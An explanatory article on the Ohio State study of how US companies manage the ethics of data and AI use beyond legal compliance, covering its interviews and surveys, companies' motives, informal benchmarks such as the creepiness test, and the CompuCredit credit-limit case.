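# The Ohio State study of business data ethics

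## Who ran the study and how it was done

The Ohio State study of business data ethics examined how companies, mostly large US ones, handle the harm that their use of data and artificial intelligence (AI) can do to others. Between September 2017 and January 2020, a team led by law professor Dennis Hirsch interviewed and surveyed the managers responsible for this work and some of their advisers. The researchers focused mainly on cases where the law allows a company to do something with its data and the company has to decide whether it should.

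*Business Data Ethics* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024), the book that reports the study's results, opens with the example of CompuCredit, an Atlanta company that marketed subprime credit cards to people who would not ordinarily qualify for a card. According to the book, the company compared past customers who had defaulted with those who had paid, and found that defaulters had used their cards far more often at pawnshops, massage parlors and marriage counselors. CompuCredit then cut the credit limits of current customers who spent in the same way.

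The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, sued CompuCredit in June 2008. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), the suspect merchants also included bars, pool halls, personal counselors and tire repair shops. CompuCredit's mailings offered credit of up to $3,250 and promoted cash advances as a benefit of the card. They failed to disclose adequately that a "behavioral" scoring model would lower the limits of people who took cash advances or paid the listed merchants. The company sometimes cut a limit below what the customer already owed and then charged an over-limit fee. The FTC called the inadequate disclosure of the model deceptive, but did not claim that scoring people on their marriage counseling was unlawful in itself.

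CompuCredit settled that December without admitting a violation, and the FTC (2008) estimated that customers would receive more than $114 million in credits. The sum is a poor measure of the harm from the scoring, because the case also covered up-front fees on a different card. Hirsch and colleagues incorrectly write in the book that the company cut the limits of risky customers in half. In the complaint, "half" refers to a separate practice of withholding part of a new customer's credit until the fourth month. The FTC gave no figure for the cuts based on scoring.

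Whether CompuCredit should have used the model is harder to settle. Fewer defaults might let the company issue more cards, at lower interest rates, to people whom other lenders turn away, and a lower limit might keep a struggling customer from going further into debt. But the policy penalizes people for trying to save their marriages and may discourage others from seeking counseling. It could also affect one race or sex more, if members of that group use the listed merchants more often. Hirsch and colleagues don't say whether the company should have used the model. They treat the cuts as lawful, which fits the FTC's complaint, but the case settled, so no court ruled on the model.

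CompuCredit's model is a fairly simple example of advanced analytics, which uses computer methods, including machine learning, to find patterns in data and make predictions or recommendations from them. The term in the study's questionnaires was "big data analytics", which was more common at the time. A company that noticed the same pattern but left marriage counseling out of its scoring would be going "beyond compliance", meaning that it acts to limit harm when no law requires it to. Data ethics management is the set of standards, roles and procedures a company uses to decide which legal uses of data and AI it will avoid or change. Most companies now call it AI ethics or responsible AI.

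Hirsch explained in a short essay for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy think tank, that the companies used "ethics" to mean doing more than the law required in order to reduce risk to individuals and society. They did not mean following a particular moral philosophy. Under this definition, what counts as data ethics management changes with the law. For example, a bias audit that a company chooses to run would no longer count once a law required it, because it would then be ordinary compliance. Readers therefore need to interpret the study's findings in light of the law from 2017 to 2020.

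Interviewees had practical reasons for looking beyond privacy law in particular. It relies largely on notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will collect and why, and they agree. This works poorly for analytics because a company may gather data from many sources, several steps removed from the people the data describe, and may discover a use for the data only after it has them. The company can't get meaningful consent in advance for a purpose nobody has thought of yet. Consent also does little to address biased predictions.

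### The questions and the team

The researchers asked how companies at the forefront of the field understood the threats their analytics posed to others, and why they tried to reduce those threats when the law did not yet require it. They also asked how the companies reduced them, including what benchmarks, management structures, processes and technical tools they used.

Much had already been written on related subjects. One group of writers set out ethical principles for AI, and Anna Jobin and colleagues had counted 84 such frameworks by 2019. Hirsch and colleagues find these too general to decide a case. A principle of beneficence could be used to support CompuCredit's policy because it protects customers from debt, or to oppose it because it discourages counseling. A second group wrote about law reform, proposing for example that companies holding personal data should owe their users the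 kind of loyalty that a fiduciary, such as a trustee, owes a client. Neither group told legislators or managers much about what companies were doing. Hirsch and colleagues do acknowledge earlier fieldwork on corporate privacy management, as well as Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf's 2020 report on "ethics owners" in technology companies.

The project was based at the Program on Data and Governance, which belongs to Ohio State's Moritz College of Law and the university's Translational Data Analytics Institute. Hirsch directs the program. Timothy Bartley and Davon Norris are sociologists. Bartley studies private regulation in global industries, and Norris studies credit scores and racial inequality. Aravind Chandrasekaran works on operations management, Srinivasan Parthasarathy on data mining and other parts of computer science, and Piers Norris Turner on moral and political philosophy. The authors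 report that their views of what they were seeing sometimes differed sharply.

Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, including Keir Lamont and Christina Drummond, published first observations from the interviews in *Corporate Data Ethics* in September 2019. They date the interviews to 2018–2019, but the fuller account of the method in the later book puts the first one in September 2017. The Program on Data and Governance released the final report, *Business Data Ethics*, on October 2, 2020, alongside a series of five webinars. The open-access Springer book came out in November 2023 with a 2024 date. Its preface begins with ChatGPT, but the newest answers in it were almost four years old by then and predate ChatGPT. The program ran a separate survey on responsible AI management in early 2023.

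Today the Program on Data and Governance runs the Ohio Data Ethics Working Group, whose members are Bread Financial, Nationwide, Intel and the university, according to the program's *Partnering with the Ohio Data Ethics Working Group*. Hirsch also directs the newer Center on Responsible AI and Governance. The center has $1.47 million from the National Science Foundation, and its industry members include Nationwide, Cisco and Meta, according to Ohio State Alumni Magazine's *Guiding AI with values that protect us all*.

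### Interviews and survey

The team conducted interviews first and used them to decide what a survey should ask. The researchers started with prominent people in the field from their own networks, then asked each interviewee to recommend others, a technique called snowball sampling. This gave them access to senior managers, who are otherwise hard to reach. They interviewed 23 people between September 2017 and March 2019, all but one by phone. The interviews lasted from 60 to 160 minutes and averaged 75.

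The interviewees' titles included privacy officer, data ethics officer, counsel and compliance executive, and their industries ranged from telecommunications and social media to pharmaceuticals and insurance. Some worked for companies that used analytics. Others advised such companies as lawyers, consultants or think tank staff, which matters when reading the quotations, since an adviser describes clients' practices at second hand. The team adjusted its questions to the type of organization but kept to the same broad subjects:

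- the risks of big data
- the reasons for reducing them
- the methods companies used to do so
- projects for the social good
- the legal environment

The researchers transcribed the interviews, sorted the material by subject and then read it closely for themes that recurred.

The online survey ran from November 2019 to January 2020. Five trade associations and think tanks sent it to their member companies: the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Future of Privacy Forum, the Information Accountability Foundation, and the Software and Information Industry Association. The team made sure that a company belonging to several of these groups received only one link.

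Of the 246 companies that received the survey, 51 responded, about one in five, and only 24 completed it. The book's survey results come from a core sample of the 31 respondents who answered the question about their company's policies on the risks of analytics. Of these, 22 finished the whole survey. Hirsch and colleagues write in their introduction of "50 or so" companies interviewed or surveyed, but the survey percentages are based on the core sample of 31, so each respondent accounts for about three percentage points.

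The core sample's percentages work out to 13 respondents in information technology, five each in communications, financial services and industrial companies, and three in health care. Roughly 30 percent of the sample was in the top size bracket, with more than 40,000 employees or more than $15 billion in revenue. Almost half of the companies had fewer than 10,000 employees.

The team used grounded theory to interpret all this. In this method, researchers develop an explanation from what they observe instead of testing a hypothesis, moving back and forth between the evidence and possible theories until they find the one that fits best. In this case, the best fit was existing research on beyond-compliance behavior and on the "social license to operate", the public acceptance a company needs to do business.

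That research had dealt mostly with pollution and with working conditions in supply chains, and the team already had some background in it. Hirsch began his teaching career in environmental law, and Bartley had written a book on private labor and land standards. The Program on Data and Governance lists a 2016 article subtitled *An Environmental Management Systems Analogy* among its faculty's earlier publications. The comparison with environmental management is therefore less of an independent discovery than it might look, though grounded theory allows researchers to start with ideas of this sort.

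### What the design can and cannot show

A study like this is good for finding out what kinds of practice exist. If a manager at one company describes a committee that reviews difficult projects and explains how cases reach it, that is useful evidence, but readers can learn very little from it about how common such committees are.

The main problem with the sample is selection. The companies had first joined an organization concerned with data and privacy, then chosen to respond, and then answered the question on policies. Each step probably favored companies that took the subject seriously. Hirsch and colleagues expect their results to be more optimistic than those of a larger or more random sample, and they write that they cannot make strong claims. The sample is also small. Even if the 31 companies had been drawn at random from a large population, a result near 50 percent would have a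 margin of error of about 18 points in either direction. Small differences between groups within the sample therefore mean very little.

Snowball sampling creates a similar problem for the interviews. People who recommend one another may attend the same conferences and pick up the same vocabulary, so their agreement could reflect a shared professional circle as much as a pattern across industry.

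Senior managers described programs that they or their colleagues ran, and advisers described a field in which they sold their services, so both had a stake in what they described. The authors acknowledge that relying on these sources prevented them from checking whether policies shaped engineers' daily work, a question other researchers have examined. They also did not test whether any practice reduced harm. They present their findings as the state of the art, explicitly not as best practice, and call for research that evaluates which approaches work.

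The authors disclose their funding sources but not the amounts. The money came from the program itself, a grant from the Risk Institute at Ohio State's business school, and a gift from Facebook, now Meta. Nothing in the book suggests that Facebook influenced the results. Hirsch and colleagues describe the Facebook–Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target voters, as the highest-profile breach of data ethics, and they are surprised that companies did not pay more attention to manipulation. Corporate support can still affect research unintentionally, for example by making researchers reluctant to ask questions that might jeopardize their future access.

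The associations' role probably matters more for the survey. Using them made sense because executives seldom answer surveys from strangers, but it limited participation to people on the membership lists of five industry-oriented groups. Managers who receive a questionnaire through such a group may see some advantage in showing that companies can govern themselves, especially when new regulation is in prospect. If so, this would have pushed the answers in the same optimistic direction as the self-selection.

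## Why companies went beyond what the law required

Companies had traditionally felt fairly safe if they followed privacy law. Interviewees told Hirsch and colleagues that following the law was no longer enough to protect companies using advanced analytics, partly because meaningful consent was hard to get in advance.

US privacy law also had gaps in coverage because it applied sector by sector, leaving social media, search engines and data brokers lightly regulated. It also generally applied only to information that identifies a person. A company can strip the identifiers from its records and build a predictive model from patterns in what remains, arguably without privacy law ever applying. Consent does not prevent bias either. A hiring model can be biased against women even if every applicant agreed to let it use her data.

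The survey asked how clearly current law addressed seven risks, and a clear majority of respondents thought it dealt with them ambiguously or not at all. Respondents thought the law covered discrimination most clearly, yet more than 40 percent still called it ambiguous on that risk. They also tended to see the law on privacy and manipulation as ambiguous, and they often said it did not cover opaque decisions, errors or, especially, job losses from automation. These are managers' impressions, and a court might interpret the law differently.

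Some of what US companies called ethics may have started as compliance with European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company process personal data without consent if its "legitimate interests" outweigh the rights of the people concerned. One interviewee saw little difference between that test and weighing the benefits and risks of an analytics project.

A gap in the law doesn't give a company any reason to hold back, however. Interviewees offered six.

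### Reputation and trust

Interviewees often named reputation and trust among their most important reasons. People who are offended by what a company does with data rarely ask whether it was legal. One interviewee mentioned that the news site ProPublica had found it could aim Facebook ads at users with "Jew hater" in their profiles. Facebook did not want to be known for that, whatever the law required. A lawyer described telling clients that a plan was legal but might earn them "a really crappy New York Times article", and then helping them find another way to reach the same business goal.

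Companies differed in whose opinion they worried about. Those that sell to consumers have the most direct reason to care, because offended customers spend less or leave. An interviewee in retail said their company first checked whether a project was lawful, then whether it put the customer first. Other companies, particularly those that don't deal directly with consumers, thought more about the general public. One interviewee said their company did data ethics work to keep its decades-old reputation as an ethical business.

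Some companies were more concerned about regulators. An incident can attract regulators' attention even if it breaks no law, and the Cambridge Analytica affair brought Facebook closer scrutiny whether or not Facebook had broken any.

Another interviewee thought business partners were the audience that mattered, because individuals don't read privacy policies. A company about to spend millions on customer-records software reads the whole contract, and it has its own reputation to protect if the supplier misuses the data.

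Reputation works as a motive only if outsiders are likely to find out what a company did. CompuCredit's customers could see that their credit limit had fallen, but not the scoring model behind it. Concern for its reputation gives a company a strong reason to avoid uses of data that would look bad in a newspaper, but a much weaker one to search for subtle errors that no outsider could detect.

### Regulation that had not arrived yet

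Companies also acted in advance of laws they expected on analytics. Some hoped to show that industry could regulate itself, so that legislators would see no need for strict rules. Others wanted to develop workable practices that legislators might copy. A third aim was to prepare early and adapt at lower cost than competitors. All the interview quotations Hirsch and colleagues give for these aims come from one adviser describing clients. The same adviser said that many organizations "just don't want to invest in something unless they have to."

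Nearly 70 percent of the survey's 31 respondents (about 21 people) agreed that there would be new state regulation of analytics within five years, and almost 50 percent (about 15 people) expected federal regulation. The survey closed in January 2020, so the five years ended at the start of 2025.

They were right about the states. By August 2023, Colorado had prohibited unfair algorithmic discrimination in insurance, and New York City, though not a state, had required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. In May 2024, Colorado enacted a broader law, Senate Bill 24-205, on AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, but its main duties had not taken effect by early 2025.

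The federal forecast is harder to judge because it was right only if respondents would have counted any new rule, not just a general statute. In 2023, Hirsch and colleagues could point only to bills, including the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, and Congress had passed neither of these by January 2025. Agencies did issue narrower rules. In 2024, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services prohibited health providers from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about patients.

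Hirsch and colleagues also credit the respondents with foreseeing that states would act before the federal government. This is too generous, since the question didn't ask which would act first. The forecast was also fairly easy, because Congress was already considering several privacy bills. As evidence of motives, though, what the respondents expected matters more than whether they were right.

### Staff, speed and competitive advantage

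Data scientists were scarce at the time and could leave an employer whose use of data offended them. An interviewee at a technology company said such companies compete in two markets, one for customers and one for talent. Employees could also press for change without leaving. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to interpret drone footage. A few months later, Google announced that it would end its involvement.

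Some companies also set limits on analytics so that they could use more of it. The adviser who described the regulatory aims called the problem "reticence risk". A company with no procedure for deciding whether a use is acceptable hears objections from every department and can't reconcile them, so the cautious side wins and the project stops. The adviser thought that such companies used only 30 or 40 percent of their data or its value. This is a consultant's estimate, but the explanation is plausible, because a clear procedure can approve projects as well as reject them.

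A surprisingly large number of interviewees said that data ethics gave their company a competitive advantage. Some meant that customers prefer a company they trust, while others had found that checking a project for harm also revealed things customers would dislike. One interviewee presented ethics questions to product teams as ways to improve the product, because the words "ethics review" made people think they were being accused of something. Hirsch and colleagues warn that data ethics managers have an interest in believing their work is good for business, and draw no conclusion about whether it is.

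### Whether values matter on their own

Several interviewees insisted that their companies acted on principle. One said that the company had strong values about protecting customers and put a lot of resources into being a good steward of information. Such statements are hard to test because principle and self-interest usually lead to the same behavior, and outsiders have to guess the mix of motives behind it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, a 2026 paper on the political economy of responsible AI, draws on work by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole that separates intrinsic, material and reputational motives for responsible behavior.

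Projects for the "social good" offer a partial test of companies' motives, since they bring no direct profit. Interviewees described using location data to plan evacuations, track infectious diseases and relieve traffic congestion. One said their chief executive thought it "profoundly wrong" that some very large data companies did almost nothing of the kind. But another publicized such projects whenever possible because they improved the company's reputation for handling data well.

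A better test would be a project that a company continued after it became costly, but Hirsch and colleagues don't describe one. They suggest that commitment depends heavily on the chief executive and individual employees, and that privately held companies have more freedom to act on their owners' values. They leave open whether most companies would pursue the public interest for its own sake.

### Outside pressure in the survey

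The survey provides some support for the reputation motive. More than 75 percent of companies in industries that had faced media pressure over data ethics had a policy on the risks of analytics, compared with 40 percent in other industries. The pattern was the same for pressure from advocacy groups and for pressure from employees or investors. None of these differences was statistically significant. If the 31 companies split about evenly between industries with and without media pressure, different answers from about five of them would have closed the gap.

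Companies that sold mainly to consumers were also more likely to have a policy than those that sold mainly to businesses (p = 0.21). If there were no real difference, random samples of this size would show a gap at least this large about one time in five. The sample wasn't random, which makes the figure even less informative. The gap is weak evidence against the view of the interviewee who stressed business partners.

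Even a significant result would not show that pressure caused the policies. About half of respondents dated the media pressure on their industry to 2015–2019, and almost three-quarters of those companies adopted their policies between 2016 and 2019. The periods overlap too much to establish which came first. Company size could produce the same pattern, since large companies attract more reporters and can afford more compliance staff. So could a scandal like Cambridge Analytica, which might lead journalists to investigate an industry and executives to write policies at the same time. Each respondent also reported both the pressure and the policy, and a manager who runs a data ethics program is probably more likely to notice critical coverage.

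### The social license to operate

Hirsch and colleagues explain these motives with a theory from research on pollution. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*, studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On average, the mills discharged 37 percent of the water pollutants their permits allowed. Because its neighbors complained, one mill spent $13 million on odor control that no law required.

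On this theory, a company operates under three licenses. Governments grant the legal license, the economic license depends on investors, lenders and customers, and communities and activists grant the social license. Communities and activists have no formal power to enforce their terms, so they work through the other two groups. For example, neighbors complain to a regulator, or Greenpeace organizes a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany and the buyers demand chlorine-free pulp from Canada.

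The economic license also limits how far a company can go. Champion, a paper company, spent $330 million on a North Carolina mill and cut some emissions far below what US rules eventually required. Then pulp prices fell, and Champion sold the mill in 1999. In the 2004 version of the study, Gunningham and colleagues conclude that the interaction between social pressure and economic constraints explains beyond-compliance behavior better than legal threats and a sense of duty to obey the law.

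Reputation and expected regulation fit this theory well. The theory also explains why the two are hard to separate, since a scandal both angers customers and gives legislators a reason to act. Employees fit too, because they can refuse to work for the company. Faster decisions and better products are ordinary business benefits that a company would want even without outside pressure. Company values fit least well, although Gunningham and colleagues found that managers' attitudes affected how mills responded to outside pressure.

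The comparison with pulp mills is weakest on visibility, because people can smell a mill but usually can't tell when a model has given them a worse offer than someone else. Gunningham and colleagues note that social pressure may be weak where people can't detect a harm or trace it to a particular business.

Companies' motives also vary with size. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, which draws on interviews with owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found that social pressure was generally weak and that regulation remained essential. In *Motivating Management*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham likewise found that fear of enforcement mattered far more to small and medium-sized companies than to large ones. The motives that large, well-known companies report may therefore not apply to smaller businesses that use the same technology.

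### The 2023 survey

*Responsible AI Management* (2024), by Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz, reports a second survey, conducted from February to July 2023. It asked US companies what they did to manage AI responsibly and what value they got from it. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) emailed the survey to 35,000 people, and three think tanks and several LinkedIn groups also circulated it. The researchers received 75 usable responses. About 80 percent came from companies with at least 1,000 employees, and 45 percent came from information technology. Cisco funded the work through an unrestricted gift.

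The survey listed 14 activities and asked which ones each company engaged in:

| Activity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Tracking law and policy on AI | 94% |
| Identifying how its AI might harm customers or others | 69% |
| Assigning responsibility to a specific person | 60% |
| Assigning responsibility to a specific unit | 60% |
| Adopting AI ethics principles | 59% |
| Setting up an internal committee | 56% |
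| Adopting internal policies | 53% |
| Using differential privacy (adding statistical noise to protect individuals) | 52% |
| Reviewing suppliers' and partners' practices | 39% |
| Training employees | 37% |
| Requiring suppliers or partners to follow set policies | 27% |
| Measuring the company's own performance | 25% |
| Measuring employees' performance | 19% |
| Setting up an external advisory board | 13% |

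Although 68 percent of respondents called responsible AI management important or extremely important to their company, only 29 percent said their company had implemented it to a large or very large extent. Nearly two-thirds said their company made ethical judgment calls ad hoc.

Respondents also rated the value their company gained in six areas, from none to a great deal. Product quality had the highest average score (2.90), followed by competitive advantage (2.62), trustworthiness (2.52), lower legal and regulatory risk (2.42), corporate values (2.09) and employee relations (1.64). They saw more value in being prepared for new laws than in making them less likely. In *Responsible AI practices help companies create value*, an Ohio State news article (Grabmeier, 2024), Hirsch said the team had not expected product quality to come first. His explanation, that employees who know the rules can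 innovate with more confidence, resembles reticence risk.

The scores are respondents' impressions, and nobody compared them with costs or measured product quality. All respondents who rated the overall value said their company got at least some, but the published percentages fit a base of 48 people, not 75. Some of them described their company's program as "nonexistent" but still reported value from it. They may have been rating the idea of responsible AI management more than anything their company had done.

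The two surveys don't show that companies moved from protecting their reputation in 2019 to improving their products in 2023, because they reached different people and asked different questions. A company might start a program because it fears a scandal and later find that its products improve, even though that was never its motive. The options also changed. The six motives in the book did not include product quality as a separate category, and the 2023 list left out faster decisions.

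### Evidence from other researchers

Independent interviews from the same year again suggest that companies feared bad publicity. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, mostly scientists and engineers, between July and September 2023. All 16 brought up avoiding bad press as a major motive, and nearly all mentioned legal compliance. Good press seemed to matter much less. Like the Ohio State team, the researchers recruited partly through their own networks, but they reached more of the people who build the systems.

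Wang and colleagues also heard that the same pressures can backfire. One company did responsible AI work but avoided anything that would make it visible, for fear that journalists would criticize the attempt. Another participant thought going beyond the law was risky because a voluntary measure might conflict with a later rule. Most participants said that revenue and the usefulness of the product came first. One doubted that any company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets."

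Staff who want more resources for this work have learned to make a business case for it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, describes papers that recommend stressing long-term benefits such as customer trust, a stronger brand and lower legal risk. This makes stated motives harder to interpret, because an employee who cares about fairness for its own sake may still present it to executives as a way to protect the brand. The review also covers research on companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations.

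The case for competitive advantage remains the least certain. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, says the market mostly doesn't reward responsible companies because buyers and investors can't identify them. In a 2026 survey it cites, 73 percent of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

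## How companies judged which uses of data were acceptable

A company that wants to do more than the law requires has to decide which uses of data to avoid, and its decision depends partly on which harms it looks for. Hirsch and colleagues asked survey respondents how much attention companies paid to seven risks of analytics. Eighty percent said privacy received a great deal of attention. Nearly half said the same of discrimination, unfair predictions and opaque decisions, and slightly fewer said it of errors. Most rated job losses from automation as essentially irrelevant.

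More than 60 percent saw manipulation as relevant, but they usually said it got only some attention. This gap surprised the authors after the Cambridge Analytica affair. It may exist because manipulation is hard to separate from ordinary marketing. A retail interviewee told marketing teams that their work was fine as long as they felt they were persuading customers, but had gone too far once it felt like manipulation.

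The ranking probably also reflects who answered. Many respondents were lawyers, and companies were already subject to privacy laws and had privacy staff, but they had no comparable department for job losses. In later research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. All four ranked privacy first, but they disagreed about fairness and transparency. In the Ohio State interviews, however, bias seemed to worry people at least as much as privacy.

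After identifying a harm, a company still has to decide what to do about it. Interviewees asked whether a company should advertise high-paid jobs equally to men and women if women's online behavior shows less interest in those jobs. The retail interviewee thought a customer's ethnicity might help the company recommend jeans that fit. Both cases carry a risk of discrimination, but reasonable people could disagree about what the company should do in either.

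### Principles and informal benchmarks

Companies could draw on many published principles. Some came from moral philosophy or human rights, such as dignity and solidarity, which an advisory group to the EU's data protection supervisor recommended. Others were closer to engineering practice, such as Google's objective that AI should "be built and tested for safety." Many survey respondents knew of documents like these, but this is less notable because three of the five documents in the survey question came from organizations that had distributed the survey to their own members.

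Hirsch and colleagues expected companies to use such principles in their decisions. But of the 14 interviewees who worked for companies, only three referred to formal principles when they explained how their companies decided. The other 11 described a heavy reliance on informal benchmarks, intuitive tests of whether a use is acceptable. The interviews included several of these:

- **The ear test:** Does the proposal sound right when someone describes it?
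- **The creepiness test:** Does the use feel creepy?
- **The grandmother test:** Would your grandmother have expected this use when she gave the company her data?
- **The newspaper test:** How would the project look in the news?
- **The Golden Rule:** Would you want someone to do this to you or your child?

These tests vary a lot in strictness. The company with the ear test used it only as a first filter and sent projects that passed to a review board. Another interviewee described imagining an hour-long conversation with the person whose data the company would use. The general rule was not to go ahead if there was any chance that the person would object. Many lawful uses of data would fail that test if a company took it literally.

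The division between the three companies and the other 11 is also not clear-cut. One of the three interviewees who cited principles, a privacy manager in health care, interpreted "autonomy" as empathy for the customer and then asked data scientists whether they felt right about what they were doing. Another, at a Silicon Valley company, said creepiness was one of the company's two main standards.

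Hirsch and colleagues give several reasons why companies relied on intuition. Principles are general and can conflict, so they tend to lead to debates that can't be resolved. The health care manager worried about "analysis paralysis." Staff also had little training in ethics. Of the 22 respondents who answered a question about training, one had a degree in ethics and six had received some ethics training outside the company, while 12 had law degrees. Finally, companies wanted to protect their reputations, and asking what people expect is a fairly direct way to do that.

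Timing may also explain some of the result, since some companies may not have had time to adopt the newer principles. The Montreal Declaration, one prominent set, appeared only in December 2018, about three months before the last interview. But industry groups had published guidance since at least 2014, and the Silicon Valley company's experience suggests that more time alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

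One company had a principle against work that represses speech, and had to consider whether helping European police investigate hate speech would violate it. The company and its advisers tried to turn its principles into a reusable set of questions, but gave up when the list reached 34 pages and was still growing. The interviewee concluded that trying to anticipate everything wasn't working.

Principles still had some use, though a more modest one than deciding cases. One interviewee thought their main value was in alerting people, such as an engineer whose job is to increase engagement, to issues they might otherwise miss.

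### Whose grandmother?

Intuition is quick, anyone can use it, and it catches some of the projects most likely to cause public outrage. But a manager who asks what their grandmother would think is usually imagining her answer, and she may have little in common with the people the project affects. If the project involves subprime credit cards, for example, a well-paid privacy officer's grandmother may never have needed one.

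Some evidence suggests that practitioners misjudge what the public cares about. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* describes a 2022 study by Jakesch and colleagues that compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the US population. The public gave more priority to transparency, accountability and privacy than practitioners did. The study measured people's own values, not their guesses about other people's, but practitioners who rely on gut feeling are likely to judge by their own priorities.

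Hirsch and colleagues call gut-level standards difficult to teach or apply consistently, but they did not test whether two reviewers would judge the same case alike. The closest recent evidence comes from a different field. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who worked on AI against human trafficking, including police, researchers, software developers and groups that support survivors. All of them broadly wanted to reduce exploitation, but they disagreed about what responsible action required. An investigator may put detection and evidence first, while someone who supports survivors may worry more about safety and surveillance. Since these people disagreed despite sharing a goal, a company's lawyer and its head of marketing probably also disagree about which uses of data are creepy.

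Companies can also be part of the reason public expectations change. One interviewee described gradually going beyond what customers expected, bringing customers and regulators along until a new norm developed. This may be harmless when people understand the change and benefit from it. But if a company helps to lower expectations and then judges itself by them, it can meet its own standard without treating anyone better.

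### Weighing risks, fixed prohibitions and precedents

A few interviewees described data ethics as risk management. The company first identifies a project's benefits, then its risks, including risks to people who aren't the company's customers. It then considers how to reduce those risks, and drops the project if the remaining risks outweigh the benefits. This method closely resembles the one in a 2014 report by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank funded largely by its corporate members.

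This is more orderly than asking whether something feels right, and the third step can make a bad project acceptable. But the final comparison still requires a judgment about how much risk is too much. One consultant calculated a net score for each project, which makes projects easier to compare, but the score still depends on judgments.

Other companies ruled out certain uses. Some would not sell data they had collected for marketing, and others would sell it to businesses but not to the government. The retailer that saw a use for ethnicity in recommending jeans refused to accept ethnic codes for its customers from third parties. Prohibitions like these are easy to teach, and different reviewers should usually apply them the same way. But they help only in cases that someone has foreseen, and the retailer's rule restricted the source of the information, not its use.

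Two companies, one in pharmaceuticals and one in health care, recorded their decisions and used them as precedents. At the pharmaceutical company, an employee with a new project first consulted the existing rules. If these were unclear, the employee asked a trained member of the ethics team, whose answer then became part of the rules. The company's interviewee compared this process to case law. At the health care company, a project that resembled an earlier one could move through review faster.

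The Silicon Valley company had no such record. Its interviewee wasn't sure that anyone wrote down the reasoning behind difficult decisions, and staff turnover was so high that someone with less than ten years at the company was among its more senior people. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that companies in highly regulated industries already had systems for recording decisions and could adapt them. This is a sensible guess based on only two examples.

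Hirsch and colleagues expected more companies to develop policies of this kind, which fall between broad principles and case-by-case intuition. Precedents seem the most promising option because they let a company learn from cases it couldn't have predicted. They can also lead a company to repeat a bad decision, especially if later reviewers follow it without checking the reasoning.

### The standards applied to the credit-limit case

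CompuCredit's decision to cut the credit limits of customers who paid for marriage counseling shows how these standards differ. Hirsch and colleagues apply principles and informal benchmarks to the case, and the rest of this illustration builds on their discussion. It does not describe CompuCredit's own reasoning.

The principle of beneficence can support either side. Justice counts more clearly against the policy, which penalizes people for doing something most would admire. A company that accepts both principles must decide for itself which matters more. Principles are more useful on secrecy. A principle of transparency would require the company to tell customers about the scoring, although the law against deception already covered much of that.

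**Informal benchmarks.** Most grandmothers would probably disapprove of cutting someone's credit for seeing a marriage counselor, and few managers would want it done to them. These tests give a quick answer, but it depends on how someone asks the question. A manager might also not want a lender to let them borrow more than they could repay. The same grandmother might not object to penalizing visits to massage parlors, even if the statistical evidence were identical. She would then be judging the merchant's respectability, which is a poor guide to whether the policy is fair or accurate.

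In risk weighing, the company would weigh fewer defaults and cheaper credit against possible bias, harm to marriages and mistakes about customers who would have paid. It could reduce these risks by removing counseling from the model, testing the cuts for bias and letting customers appeal. It could also measure how much worse the model predicted default without counseling. If the difference was small, the company would have little reason to keep counseling in the model, but if it was large, the company would have to compare financial losses with damage to marriages, which have no common unit. The policy would also mostly benefit different people from those it harmed.

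A fixed rule against using counseling or medical payments in credit decisions would settle the matter immediately. But the company would need to have adopted it before anyone found the pattern, and it would not cover payments to pawnshops or tire repair shops. The model might also penalize another purchase that customers who pay for counseling tend to make.

A precedent system would offer no answer the first time the issue came up. If the company then decided to leave counseling out of its model, that decision would help when a later model penalized payments to an addiction clinic. Whether it also covered pawnshops would depend on the recorded reason. Pawnshops could stay in the model if the reason was that customers shouldn't suffer for seeking help, but not if it was that a lender shouldn't judge people by where they shop. If the company recorded only the decision, no one could tell from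 the record which reason applied.

Risk weighing works best in this case, mainly because it leads the company to consider changing the model instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. It would work even better with a record of earlier decisions, since the company would not have to debate the value of counseling anew each time.

### What technical tools can't decide

Differential privacy is a technical tool that adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person in a dataset. Two interviewees pointed out that it doesn't determine whether a company should do an analysis at all. One gave the example of using data to work out which traits indicate that someone is gay. A company could use differential privacy to protect everyone in the dataset and still do that analysis.

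CompuCredit could have used differential privacy to study its past customers and still found the link between counseling and default. It could then have applied the finding to current customers, whose purchases it already knew. Those customers would have lost their credit even though the past customers' privacy was protected.

### Whether companies now have working rules

According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, companies are increasingly adopting formal internal policies, and some have moved from voluntary guidelines to mandatory checklists and internal audits. Some leading companies require AI products to meet specific risk thresholds before release. This is at least a partial move toward the policies that Hirsch and colleagues found missing.

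Many of these rules still don't tell staff what to do in a particular case. More than 100 of the 161 studies in the review found that policies, guidelines and tools were too abstract to apply to real development work. That total includes studies from as early as 2019, so it can't show whether the problem is getting smaller. But practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 still struggled to apply their companies' policies in their daily engineering work.

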